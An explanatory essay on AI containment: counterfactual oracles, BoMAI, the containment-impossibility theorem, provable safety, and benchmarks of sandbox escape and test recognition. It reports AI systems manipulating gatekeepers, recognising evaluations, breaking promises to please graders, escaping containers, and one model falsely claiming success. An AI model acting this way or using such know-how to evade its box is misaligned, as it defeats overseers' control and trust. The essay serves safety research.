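The remaining proposal is to have a second AI advise the gatekeeper. Wachowiak and colleagues tested a "warden", a weaker model that read the conversation and sent the user private warnings but couldn't block anything. With the warden, an AI with a hidden goal got its way in 30.4 percent of decisions, down from 65.4 percent. The warden also made people more suspicious of honest assistants, whose success rate fell by 8.6 percentage points. Letting an AI with a hidden goal succeed 30 percent of the time is still far too risky when the decision is whether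 to open a box, so a warden can only supplement the other measures.

Harmful persuasion may also be hard to recognise. Akbulut and colleagues counted the manipulative techniques in the model's messages and found that a higher count did not reliably mean more success. In the debate experiments, participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate. Gatekeepers therefore can't rely on noticing when an AI is misleading them, and a warden that looks only for familiar signs of manipulation could miss a calm, plausible falsehood.

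### Harm without a release

All of these defences protect the decision to open the box, but an AI may be able to escape without anyone opening it. Under Yudkowsky's rules, the AI player doesn't win just by getting the gatekeeper to accept a complex blueprint for a manufacturing device, though a real AI could escape that way. He excluded such cases to keep the game about persuasion. He also proposed a variant in which the AI player can win by tricking the gatekeeper into accepting a harmful gift, with a third person as judge.

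*Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible* (2018) examines this problem through an imaginary message containing an AI, sent by another civilisation. People run the AI on an isolated computer on the moon, with bombs ready to destroy it. The AI offers a cure for cancer, but the cure requires building tiny robots from blueprints that nobody understands. People could decline to build them, but they would then lose the kind of benefit they ran the AI to get.

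A committee could study these blueprints for months and approve them in good faith without anyone suggesting that the AI be released. Separating the people who read the AI's answers from those who can release it wouldn't help, because the laboratory wants somebody to use the answer. An independent check of the answer is the useful safeguard, but for a new medicine that may take years of trials, which would still miss any harm that appears only after they end.

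## Can an AI be designed to have no reason to leave?

Locks, bandwidth limits and committees of gatekeepers are precautions in case the AI inside the box tries to get out. Some researchers have instead tried to remove the motive, by designing an AI that would gain nothing from leaving or from manipulating the people who read its output. Their designs still need a box, because they work by controlling when the AI can earn a reward.

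Many such designs start from the oracle, an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) reviewed ways of controlling an oracle and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell recommended building an oracle with no internet access and a restricted range of answers if superintelligence were known to be only a decade away.

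### Why an oracle might manipulate its readers

Suppose developers reward an oracle for accurate forecasts, and someone asks whether a certain bank will fail this month. If the oracle answers "yes" and the answer becomes public, customers may rush to withdraw their money, which may make the bank fail. The oracle would then have earned its reward by causing the failure it predicted. According to *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), an oracle with a lot of freedom in how it phrases an answer may well choose a phrasing that makes the answer come true. People who ask about risks usually want the opposite, a warning that leads them to prevent what it describes.

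An oracle might also gain from more computing power, easier questions or direct control over its own reward, and it could get any of these by influencing people. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) modelled the worst case, assuming that the box has no leaks, that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, and that at least one of its possible answers would lead to its release and the highest possible reward. An oracle that maximises reward will give that answer, whatever the question was. They chose the worst case because nobody knows how easily answers can manipulate people, and because a design that is safe in the hardest case should also be safe in easier ones.

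### Rewarding only the answers nobody reads

One way to remove the incentive is to switch the oracle off, unrewarded, before anyone reads each answer. But an oracle that never earns a reward has no reason to answer well. Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle solves this with a lottery:

1. Someone asks for the value of a measurable quantity *F*, such as a company's profit next quarter.
2. The oracle gives its answer, *o*, and the system keeps it hidden.
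3. A random draw decides whether to erase the answer, which happens with some small probability.
4. If there is no erasure, the system gives the oracle a reward of zero and shuts it down. Only then do people read the answer.
5. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automated judge waits for the true value of *F* and rewards the oracle for its accuracy.

The reward is therefore *R* = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*), where *I* is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, and *S* is a scoring rule that favours accurate answers. A common rule is minus the squared error, −(*F* − *o*)². The expected squared error equals the variance of *F* plus the squared distance between *o* and the average value of *F*. The oracle controls only the distance, so it scores best by answering with the average. Because the answer is scored only after an erasure, this is the average value of *F* when nobody reads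 the answer and it therefore can't affect *F*.

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated this with 26 fictional companies. If nobody sees the forecast, each company makes a fixed profit between 0 and 25. If the forecast is public, investors and customers react to it, and the company makes 70 percent of that fixed profit plus 60 percent of whatever the oracle predicted. Take a company whose fixed profit is 6, and suppose that 1 percent of answers are erased and that the score is 100 minus the squared error:

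| Answer | Profit if nobody reads it | Profit if people read it | Reward for an ordinary oracle, scored on its public answers | Expected reward for a counterfactual oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 7.8 | 96.8 | 1.00 |
| 10.5 | 6 | 10.5 | 100 | 0.80 |

The ordinary oracle earns the most reward by predicting 10.5, because issuing that forecast makes it come true, while the counterfactual oracle earns the most by predicting 6. Even if reading "10.5" would lead people to release the counterfactual oracle, that answer would earn it nothing extra, because the system would already have fixed its reward at zero and shut it down.

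The drawback is that the forecast describes a slightly different world, one where nobody reads it. In the experiment, a small neural network learned to predict outcomes almost perfectly in cases where its forecasts went unread, but its public forecasts stayed wrong. For the most profitable company, the forecast would be 25 and the actual profit 32.5. This matters less for warnings, since someone who asks how bad an epidemic will get may want to know what would happen if nobody acted on the answer.

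The design also relies heavily on the automated judge, which receives the answer even after an erasure. If an answer could corrupt the judge, the oracle would again have a reason to manipulate its reader. This concern is realistic because OpenAI's agents worked on manipulating their scoring system in July 2026.

The judge must also be able to find out the truth. Asking whether a medical treatment works is useful only if researchers actually test the treatment after an erasure. People can't put the same question to a second oracle after an erasure, because the first oracle might anticipate this and would then be forecasting a world in which people do read an answer.

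Learning is also slow, because the oracle learns only from erased answers. If 1 percent are erased, it needs about 50,000 questions to get 500 training examples. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variant in which answers are erased only in the imagined world that the oracle uses for planning, so people don't lose any real answers. But the developers then have to control how the oracle models the world.

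Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, picks from a short list of answers that people consider safe. This limits how much information the oracle can send, but people read every answer, so its forecasts can still be self-fulfilling. If it names the share that will rise most this week, investors may buy that share and push up its price. Some questions are easier to score fairly. For example, a funder looking for the most promising research project could support both the oracle's choice and a randomly chosen project, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice did.

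A low-bandwidth oracle must care only about the reward for its next answer, or it could give a series of harmless answers that add up to a harmful message. Using several oracles creates the same problem. Suppose people are confident that any message of up to five bits is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so the answer takes ten bits. They could ask each of two oracles for half the answer. Unless they can check and reward the first half before requesting the second, the oracles might jointly send a dangerous ten-bit message. Bostrom suggested building several slightly different oracles and showing people only the answers on which all of them agree. That could fail in a similar way if the oracles can predict one another and would all benefit from the same lie.

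### Sealing the operator in with the AI

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes BoMAI, short for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, which chooses its actions only to maximise its total reward for the current episode. Each episode is a conversation with a human operator, who sits in a sealed room with the computer. At each step, BoMAI displays some text, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and BoMAI gets zero for every remaining step.

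Suppose an episode has ten steps, and after the fourth BoMAI persuades the operator to leave and do something on its behalf. BoMAI loses the rewards for the remaining six steps, and whatever the operator does outside comes too late to add to the first four. This reverses the incentive in Yudkowsky's game, where the AI player wins by getting out. Cohen and colleagues included the operator to score tasks that need human judgement, such as constructing a good argument, rather than to guard BoMAI.

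They also found a gap in this reasoning. The computer stores the rewards in its memory, and somebody could alter that memory after the episode. BoMAI has to learn how the world works from experience, and if nobody has ever tampered with the memory, two world-models would fit that experience equally well: one in which its reward is the number the operator typed, and one in which its reward is whatever number the memory ends up holding. Under the second model, BoMAI could get more reward by tricking the operator into starting an outside process that later changes the memory.

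Cohen and colleagues' solution is to bias BoMAI against world-models that need a lot of memory during an episode. A model in which the outside world stays frozen until the door opens only has to simulate the room, while a model in which tampering increases reward must also simulate what happens outside. BoMAI multiplies each model's initial probability by *β*, a number between 0 and 1, for every cell of memory the model can use during an episode. If *β* is one half and the tampering model needs ten more cells, it starts out 1,024 times less probable, other things being equal. That ratio stays the same as long as both models predict BoMAI's experience equally well. The longer *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) extends the penalty to the size of the model's program, but the safety argument is the same.

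The main safety result is the Eventual Benignity theorem. A world-model is benign if its rewards don't depend on outside events caused by BoMAI's actions in the same episode. Cohen and colleagues proved that, as *β* approaches zero, the probability that BoMAI uses only benign world-models from some episode onwards approaches 1. They also proved that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor, who chooses its actions in some episodes, but less and less often.

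The safety theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The true world must be among the possibilities that BoMAI considers. This would require BoMAI to simulate the entire world, along with many alternatives, so nobody could actually run it.
- Any sufficiently accurate world-model that isn't benign must need more memory than the true one. As preliminary evidence, Cohen and colleagues looked at successful programs for ten simple control tasks and found that larger environments generally went with larger neural networks.
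- Nobody tampers with the computer, and no information leaves the room while the door is shut.

Cohen and colleagues sketched a room to meet the last condition, which they thought a large company could afford. The operator sits in a glass box inside two concrete boxes, with a near-vacuum around the glass and another between the concrete boxes. The operator types by blocking laser beams. If sensors detect air leaking into either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole structure with the operator inside. They expected the operator's job to be much safer than a coal miner's.

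The theorem also does not establish how long BoMAI would take to become unambitious. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that it would learn early on that opening the door ends its rewards, well before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. They acknowledge that this part is "hand-waving".

Even an unambitious BoMAI could give bad advice, because a convincing wrong answer gets as much reward as a correct one and BoMAI is indifferent to harm outside the room. Cohen and colleagues consider this tolerable, since people can discover the mistake and try again with a better understanding of the problem. That seems right for a faulty mathematical argument, but less so for a blueprint that causes irreversible damage once built.

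BoMAI could threaten to cause harm in the outside world unless the operator gave it high rewards. Cohen and colleagues reply that it can affect the outside world only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving. This answer works if the operator recognises the threat and can tell which actions would carry it out.

BoMAI is also a poor model for today's agents. An agent that repairs a web shop has to download packages and change files while it works, so its actions affect the outside world before its task ends. Developers could score it separately on each task, but outside events could still influence the score.

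### Keeping the AI ignorant

Another approach is to keep the AI from learning that there is anything outside its box, or anyone to persuade. One way is to put it in a simulated world like the one Chalmers described. According to the Alignment Forum's entry on boxing, any hostile intentions would appear there first.

Such a test is informative only if the AI believes the simulation is real, or at least doesn't act on its doubts. An AI that suspected it was being tested could behave well until its developers released it. Keeping it fooled may be difficult, as Chalmers expected. Cohen and colleagues note that a sufficiently advanced agent in BoMAI's room would infer that an outside world exists, even without observing it directly.

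Developers could also restrict what the AI learns from. One Alignment Forum post argues for training leading models only on text in Sumerian, a dead language of ancient Mesopotamia. Almost nobody could talk to such a model without a translator, and developers could build a translator that passes on only approved subjects. The content of the text would still be a problem, because even from chemistry papers a model could learn that scientists have laboratories, compete for credit and make mistakes. Removing every fact about people would therefore mean removing much of the science as well.

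Current language models are far from this kind of ignorance, and they are fairly good at recognising artificial situations. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 records of conversations and agent tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. On a scale where guessing gets 0.5 and perfect discrimination gets 1, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. A score of 0.89 means that, given one random test and one random real case, the model would rate the test as more test-like 89 percent of the time.

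In each of the three companies' model families, the newest model did best. The companies have since released more capable models, which would probably score higher. Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognize a test when asked, which is easier than raising the possibility unprompted in the middle of a task.

Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Knecht and colleagues in which saying they were being tested had little effect on how reasoning models behaved. But it also reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. In another experiment, researchers trained a model to act differently when it noticed a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during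 the test as it did with real users. This technique might make a simulated world more convincing, but it requires access to the model's internals and some confidence that the adjustment worked.

### Does a trained AI pursue its reward?

The counterfactual oracle and BoMAI maximise a reward by definition. Developers of current models can't install a goal this way. They let a model attempt many tasks, score the results, and adjust its weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Training therefore selects for behaviour, and different goals can produce the same behaviour in training.

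*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites two well-known examples from simpler systems. A game-playing agent that earned its reward by collecting a coin learned to run to the right instead. A system meant to detect pneumonia in X-rays learned to recognise which hospital had taken them.

Training can also spread traits that nobody rewards. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this in a small artificial model where the reward depended only on the quality of each action. A trait that tended to accompany good actions became more common, and one that tended to accompany bad actions became rarer.

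Suppose that training a counterfactual oracle produces a system whose real aim is to gain people's trust and eventually influence them. Accurate forecasts serve that aim, so this oracle scores as well after erasures as an honest one. The zero reward for answers that people read does not restrain it, because it was never pursuing the reward. A system trained in short episodes might also acquire a goal that extends well beyond them, which would give it a reason to want the door open. A model released with fixed weights may receive no reward at all, and its behaviour depends on what it learned in training.

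There is evidence that some models become more interested in reward as training continues. Højmark and colleagues studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They trained some copies of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewarded completing tasks and the company's leadership valued honesty. For other copies, they swapped the two preferences. The models then faced a programming task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A late version broke the promise 87 percent of the time when taught that the grader rewarded completion, and 9 percent when taught that it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent.

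This result is encouraging for BoMAI in one respect, because BoMAI needs an agent that cares about its reward. But it doesn't show that the models would stop caring about reward when an episode ends. A model might seek its grader's approval for the sake of approval, or to protect some other goal, for instance by avoiding changes to its weights. Højmark and colleagues' measure of reward-seeking deliberately covers both, but only the first kind of model would fit the theory. Even that model could be dangerous in an ordinary computer system, where it might be able to take control of the scoring process.

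It is also hard to learn a model's goal by asking or testing it. In examples that Højmark and colleagues selected, models recognised that a choice between the grader and the user was a test. One sided with the user because it expected graders to reward that.

The counterfactual oracle's lottery offers some protection here. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Wei Dai equates the design with supervised learning on randomly selected episodes, which is close to methods that developers already use. Because the draw comes after the answer, even a model that excels at spotting tests can't know which answers the judge will score. If it regularly sacrificed accuracy to manipulate readers, its score would fall and training would tend to remove the habit. But training corrects repeated behavior, and a single answer might do serious harm. If 1 percent of answers are erased and an oracle manipulates its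 readers only once, there is a 99 percent chance that they will read that answer and the judge will never score it.

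## Has containment been proved impossible?

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues proved that no procedure can correctly judge, for every program, whether running it would be harmless. Developers who are unsure what a trained AI wants therefore can't count on working out in advance whether it would do harm. The proof is sound, but it establishes less than the title suggests, because most boxes don't depend on predicting what a program will do.

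### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run forever. For example, a program could try every combination of positive whole numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* greater than 2, and stop if it finds one where *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ. Around 1637, Pierre de Fermat claimed that no such numbers exist, which would mean that the program never stops. Nobody could be sure until Andrew Wiles proved it in 1995. Running the program would not have settled the question, because a program that has run for a century might still stop the next day.

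The halting problem is to find one method that works out, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no such method exists. If one did, a programmer could use it to write a program called Contrary, which takes the text of any program and checks whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. Contrary then runs forever if the answer is "stops" and stops if the answer is "runs forever". When Contrary is given its own text, it does the opposite of the method's answer, so the method is wrong.

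Turing proved that no single method can determine, for every program, whether it will halt, but people can still settle particular cases. Wiles settled one when he proved Fermat's Last Theorem, because the proof means that a program searching for a counterexample will never halt.

### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues describe a superintelligent machine as a program *R* that takes the state of the world, *D*, as input and acts on the world according to its output. They assume it can simulate any other program. They call the machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm to humans, "and allows it otherwise". Such a strategy therefore needs a function Harm(*R*, *D*), which returns TRUE if running *R* on *D* would harm people and FALSE if not.

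The proof turns a solution to this problem into a solution to the halting problem:

1. Take any program *T* and any input *I*. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs *T* on *I* in isolation, where it can't affect anybody, and then runs a routine that harms people.
2. HaltHarm reaches the harmful routine only if *T* stops. If *T* runs forever, HaltHarm never hurts anyone.
3. Apply Harm to HaltHarm. The result is TRUE if *T* stops on *I* and FALSE if it doesn't.
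4. Harm would therefore solve the halting problem for every *T* and *I*. Turing showed that nothing can do that, so Harm can't exist.

If *T* is the program that searches for exceptions to Fermat's Last Theorem, HaltHarm hurts people only if *T* finds one. To decide whether this short program was safe to run, a correct Harm function would have had to solve a problem that took mathematicians more than three centuries.

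### What the theorem leaves open

Without the words "and allows it otherwise", containment would be trivial, since a controller could prevent all harm by blocking every program. The theorem rules out a controller that makes no mistakes in either direction, but not one that errs only on the side of caution. Such a controller could spend a limited time looking for a proof that a program is harmless, and refuse to run anything it can't prove safe. It would never run a harmful program, but it would always refuse some harmless ones, because otherwise it would solve the halting problem.

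Particular programs can be proved safe even when no general method exists. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrated the difficulty with busy beavers, simple imaginary computers that write as many symbols as possible before they stop. For those with five internal states, the record in 2016 was 4,098 symbols after 47,176,870 steps, and nobody had managed to analyse about 40 of the rival machines. Alfonseca and colleagues thought it reasonable to assume that judging a superintelligence would be harder still. In 2024, volunteers in the online Busy Beaver Challenge produced a computer-checked proof that no five-state machine runs for longer than the record holder and then stops. Their arguments fitted these machines and did not provide a method for machines of every size.

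A cautious controller would be useless if it had to refuse every capable AI, and Alfonseca and colleagues expected something like this. They dismissed formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets a specification, because it worked only for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as those for scheduling trains. A superintelligence that helped with epidemics or climate change would need the state of the world as its input. That is a good reason to doubt that anyone will prove a whole superintelligence harmless, but the doubt is about practical difficulty and doesn't follow from the theorem.

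A box can avoid the difficulty because it can work without any analysis of the program inside it. The simplest example is memory protection, which almost every modern computer has. The operating system's kernel keeps a table of the parts of memory that each program may use. Whenever a program tries to read or write memory, the processor checks the address against the table. If the access isn't allowed, the processor interrupts the program and hands control to the kernel, which usually shuts the program down. Each check covers one address at one moment, so it doesn't require predicting what the program will do next.

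Suppose the harmful routine in HaltHarm tries to overwrite another program's data. No general method can determine whether HaltHarm will ever reach that routine, but memory protection blocks the overwrite if it does. File permissions and network rules work the same way.

This works only for rules that a computer can check at the moment of each action, such as "write only to these addresses." It can't enforce "give no advice that will hurt anyone," because the harm depends on what people do with the advice afterwards. If a boxed AI hands over blueprints for a cancer cure, its keepers still have to predict the consequences of using them, and memory protection doesn't help with that. The theorem is therefore a poor objection to restricting what a running program can do, but it points to a real difficulty with the program's outputs.

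The proof also doesn't depend on the AI being intelligent. Given enough memory, a word processor that runs its users' scripts can simulate any other program, so it is just as impossible to build a perfect harm checker for everything it might run. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people run billions of programs without any guarantee that opening a phone app won't lead to nuclear war, and that people are rightly confident in practice. They doubt that this confidence can carry over to a superintelligence. They may be right, since a superintelligence, unlike a phone app, might search for the weak point in its box. But that is a claim about the AI's skill and goals, and the theorem provides no evidence for it.

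Turing assumed unlimited memory, and although real computers have a fixed amount, this offers no practical way around the argument. A program with fixed memory and no new input must eventually either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself forever, so in principle someone could find out which by waiting. But even a single kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, a number with more than 2,400 digits.

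### Yampolskiy's broader claim

Yampolskiy, who proposed levels of restriction for a boxed AI in 2012, argued in a 2020 paper on controllability that no method can fully control advanced AI, whether by limiting what the AI can do or by shaping its goals. In his view, the best people can hope for is "Safer AI". He relies on arguments from several fields instead of one central theorem.

Yampolskiy's case rests partly on the burden of proof. Computer scientists usually check that a problem is solvable before they invest in solving it, and he found no proof, or even a rigorous argument, that the control problem is solvable. The complaint is fair, but the lack of a proof doesn't show that the problem is unsolvable. He says in his introduction that it can't be solved, but a page later he writes that nobody knows its status "with any degree of confidence". He also grants that people can verify and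 completely control a program that plays noughts and crosses, so on his view control must become impossible somewhere between that program and a superintelligence.

Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky's observation that people use "impossible" both for what someone has disproved from stated axioms and for "I can't see any way to do that". Yampolskiy was aiming to show impossibility in the first sense, and Alfonseca and colleagues did so for perfect prediction of harm. Most other arguments against boxing, including Vinge's example of a prisoner who talks his way out of the house, are closer to the second sense.

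His conclusion also depends on a demanding standard. Where human extinction is at stake, he writes, "there is no such thing as partial safety". By that standard, any box that might fail is inadequate, and showing this hardly requires a mathematical proof. People who see a lower risk as an improvement can agree with many of his arguments and still favor using a box.

### Making the AI supply the proof

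Tegmark and Omohundro share Yampolskiy's worry about superintelligence but draw nearly the opposite lesson from mathematics. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), they argue that however intelligent an AI is, "it can't do what's provably impossible". They want people to build computers and dangerous equipment so that harmful actions are provably impossible.

Their main tool is proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula proposed in 1998. Whoever writes a program also supplies a proof that it will obey a stated rule. The computer that receives the program checks the proof and runs the program only if the proof is valid. The check doesn't depend on trusting the author, so the author could be a hostile AI. The halting problem doesn't rule out this kind of cautious controller.

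The scheme works because proofs are much easier to check than to find. The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length in symbols, so splitting a proof into shorter ones makes the search much smaller. If each symbol could take only two values, there would be about a trillion candidates for a 40-symbol proof, but only about two million in total for two separate 20-symbol proofs. Checking a finished proof takes time roughly proportional to its length, and one widely used checker has only 300 lines of code. People would need to understand the rule and the checker, but they could leave the proof to an AI.

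Tegmark and Omohundro would extend this to hardware. A chip would run a program only if it came with a suitable proof, and a DNA synthesis machine would require one before making a molecule. They considered neural networks, which include all the leading language models, "far too messy" to verify. They therefore proposed using a network to discover useful knowledge, then having AI tools extract that knowledge and rewrite it as ordinary, provable code. This is the most speculative step, and today's commercial models are still neural networks. Tegmark and Omohundro also concede that an AI may need human-level intelligence before it can turn its own knowledge into code, which some researchers think would be too late.

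They call their approach the only path to controllable AGI. They argue that if no proof of a safety property exists, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful AI may find that way. This applies only when no proof exists at all. A box that people haven't managed to prove secure may still be secure.

Boxing needs only a more modest version of this programme, in which people prove properties of the enclosure but not of the AI. A kernel or network filter is ordinary software and far simpler than a language model. *Containment Verification* proposes a software layer that follows this approach. Tegmark and Omohundro also recommend starting with computer security, because it is easier to specify than "don't harm humans".

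### What people and AI have proved so far

The best-known proof of this kind concerns seL4, a small kernel that keeps programs apart. Memory protection depends on such a kernel because a bug in the code that fills in the page tables could give a program access it shouldn't have. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that the proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of code. At that rate, a proof for a million-line program would take about 2,300 person-years, which explains why few companies tried.

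AI has reduced the work needed to produce machine-checked proofs. A model that makes things up is normally a poor source of mathematics, but Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that a proof checker rejects its mistakes and makes it try again. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) presented a complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, 13 million lines long, which Claude had written in 11 days, largely by itself. The proof is a machine-checked reason to believe that the version of HaltHarm that looks for exceptions to Fermat's claim is harmless.

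The following month, Anthropic and its partner Theorem applied the same ability to everyday software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, which are shared components used to build larger programs. The project started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of inputs to see whether any crash it, and Claude had to prove that no input would. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the guarantees cover 239 such tests, for inputs smaller than 64 megabytes. The number of possible inputs below that size has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never cover them all.

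A report on the Russian technology site OpenNET, *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), puts the total at about 180 million lines of proof. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed. This matters for containment because the software around a sandbox uses libraries like these to unpack files and read data, and memory errors in such code are a common source of security holes.

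In November 2026, a Google DeepMind project proved security properties of the software behind the messaging app Signal (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, *AlphaProof Code*, 2026). One is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys still can't read earlier messages. The proof covers a small program for one-to-one messaging, not the whole Signal library (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness*, 2026). AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor descriptions that people have to trust. That trusted part is three times as long as the seL4 kernel.

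The proofs for Signal and for the 123 libraries are about the compiled program, the instructions that the processor runs. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, describes a similar proof for the type of processor found in most servers, and explains that with such a proof nobody has to trust the compiler, the software that translates a programmer's code into those instructions.

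None of these projects covers a complete AI sandbox, including its kernel, its proxy, its package service and the software that reads the model's output. A few years ago, cost alone would have ruled out a project that did, but cost is now a much weaker objection.

### What a proof leaves out

A machine-checked proof shows that a mathematical model of a program meets a written specification, but the specification may be wrong. When a flaw in an Anthropic product exposed users' files to theft, the sandbox was correctly enforcing a rule that allowed traffic to an approved destination. An attacker could have taken the files even if engineers had proved that the sandbox enforced the rule perfectly. The proofs for the 123 libraries have a similar limit, since a program can give a wrong answer without crashing. In *The proof is in the spec* (2026), Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification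 company, say they think writing specifications and models has replaced writing proofs as the bottleneck.

Keles (2026) argues in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people should name the properties they have proved instead of calling software "formally verified". He points out that seL4 and CompCert, a verified compiler, went through extensive review and still had bugs. AI has since produced far more proofs than reviewers can examine with the same care.

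A proof's model of the machine may also leave something out. Proofs about kernels generally assume that the processor behaves as its manual describes. In 2018, researchers revealed Meltdown, a flaw in many Intel processors that let programs read memory they should not have been able to access. Proving the kernel's code correct would not have exposed the flaw, because it was in the processor. Most models also omit timing, heat and power use, so a system with a correct proof can still leak information through Lampson's covert channels.

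Verified code also relies on code that nobody has verified. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026), a sharp criticism of the company Cryspen, describes an encryption library that Cryspen had advertised as formally verified but that produced wrong results because of a bug in an internal component. A week later, Bhargavan wrote for Cryspen in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026) that developers must state verification guarantees precisely, and the company began revising its documentation. A verified sandbox connected to an unverified package service could fail in the same way.

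The checker is a smaller worry. Kleppmann considers it "virtually impossible" to get an invalid proof past one, because checkers are short and people have verified them. Keles reports that when experts assess new AI proofs, they still consider whether the model might have exploited a flaw in the checker. The concern is greater for boxing than for ordinary software, because a misaligned AI that wrote the proof for its own enclosure would have a motive to look for such a flaw. Running the proof through several independently written checkers would make exploiting a flaw much harder.

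A proof that an enclosure is secure does not cover the people who control access to it. Tegmark and Omohundro think it is easy to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials, but a system would still meet that specification if an administrator gave the credentials to the AI. They expect advanced AIs to manipulate people through persuasion, bribery and blackmail, so they want secure hardware, rather than a few officials, to enforce the conditions for dangerous actions. People would still have to write those conditions and sometimes change them. For that, Tegmark and Omohundro suggest further rules, such as a fixed voting procedure, but a persuasive AI could still try to manipulate the voters.

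## What do tests of sandbox escape measure?

Nobody has proved a complete AI sandbox secure, so developers have to test the ones they use. A "sandbox escape test" may measure whether a model can get out when told to, whether it will try to get out without being told, or whether a particular sandbox is secure. The answers are largely independent. A model that can escape many sandboxes when told to may never try to on its own, and neither fact shows whether a particular sandbox is secure.

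Two published tests, SandboxEscapeBench and Siren, deal with the questions about the model. Testing a box requires a different set-up.

| Question | Test | The model's instructions | The sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the model get out? | SandboxEscapeBench | Escape | Has a flaw planted on purpose |
| Will it go out unasked? | Siren | Do a routine job | Has a flaw planted on purpose and bait outside |
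| Does this box hold? | An attack on the box actually in use | Escape, then stop and report | Has no known flaw |

### Can a model get out when told to?

Researchers from AISI and the University of Oxford released SandboxEscapeBench in March 2026. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., 2026) describes the benchmark's 18 tasks, each built around a container with a known weakness. Some weaknesses are careless settings of the kind developers leave in hurried prototypes. Others are faults in container software or in the operating system's kernel that were fixed years ago. Experts estimate that a security professional would need less than ten minutes for the easiest tasks and one to two hours for the hardest.

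The agent has a command line inside the container. It is told to escape, but not which weakness is present. To prove it escaped, it must retrieve a flag from outside the container. The container runs inside a virtual machine with no known flaws, so an agent that escapes is still in a second sandbox.

Each model had five attempts at each task. In the original tests, it could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) per attempt. Marchand and colleagues soon added newer models and raised the limit to 100 million.

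| Model | Token limit per attempt | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.5 million | 16% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.5 million | 18% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5 million | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 49% |
| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 66% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 100 million | 67% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 84% |

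The last four percentages follow from the reported numbers of failures, if each model made all 90 attempts.

Claude Opus 4.5's total implies that it escaped nearly every time in the six easiest tasks. It succeeded in 40 percent of attempts at the seven medium-difficulty tasks and solved none of the five hardest. Many attempts cost only about a dollar. Success rates rose fairly steadily each time the token limit was multiplied, so a model that fails with a small token limit might succeed with a larger one.

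In a variant of the test, Marchand and colleagues told the model which weakness to use. Opus 4.5's success rate on hard tasks roughly doubled, while GPT-5's hardly changed. Much of the difficulty for Opus 4.5 therefore seems to have been finding the weakness.

As in ExploitGym, a model's willingness to attempt the tasks affects its score. GPT-5.2 did much worse than the older GPT-5, but it refused four of the 18 tasks at the start and stopped early in 92 percent of its failed attempts. Opus 4.5 never stopped early. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, wrongly claimed success in 87 percent of its failures and once submitted 94 wrong flags in a single attempt. This is a good reason to have a program check the flag rather than rely on the agent's report.

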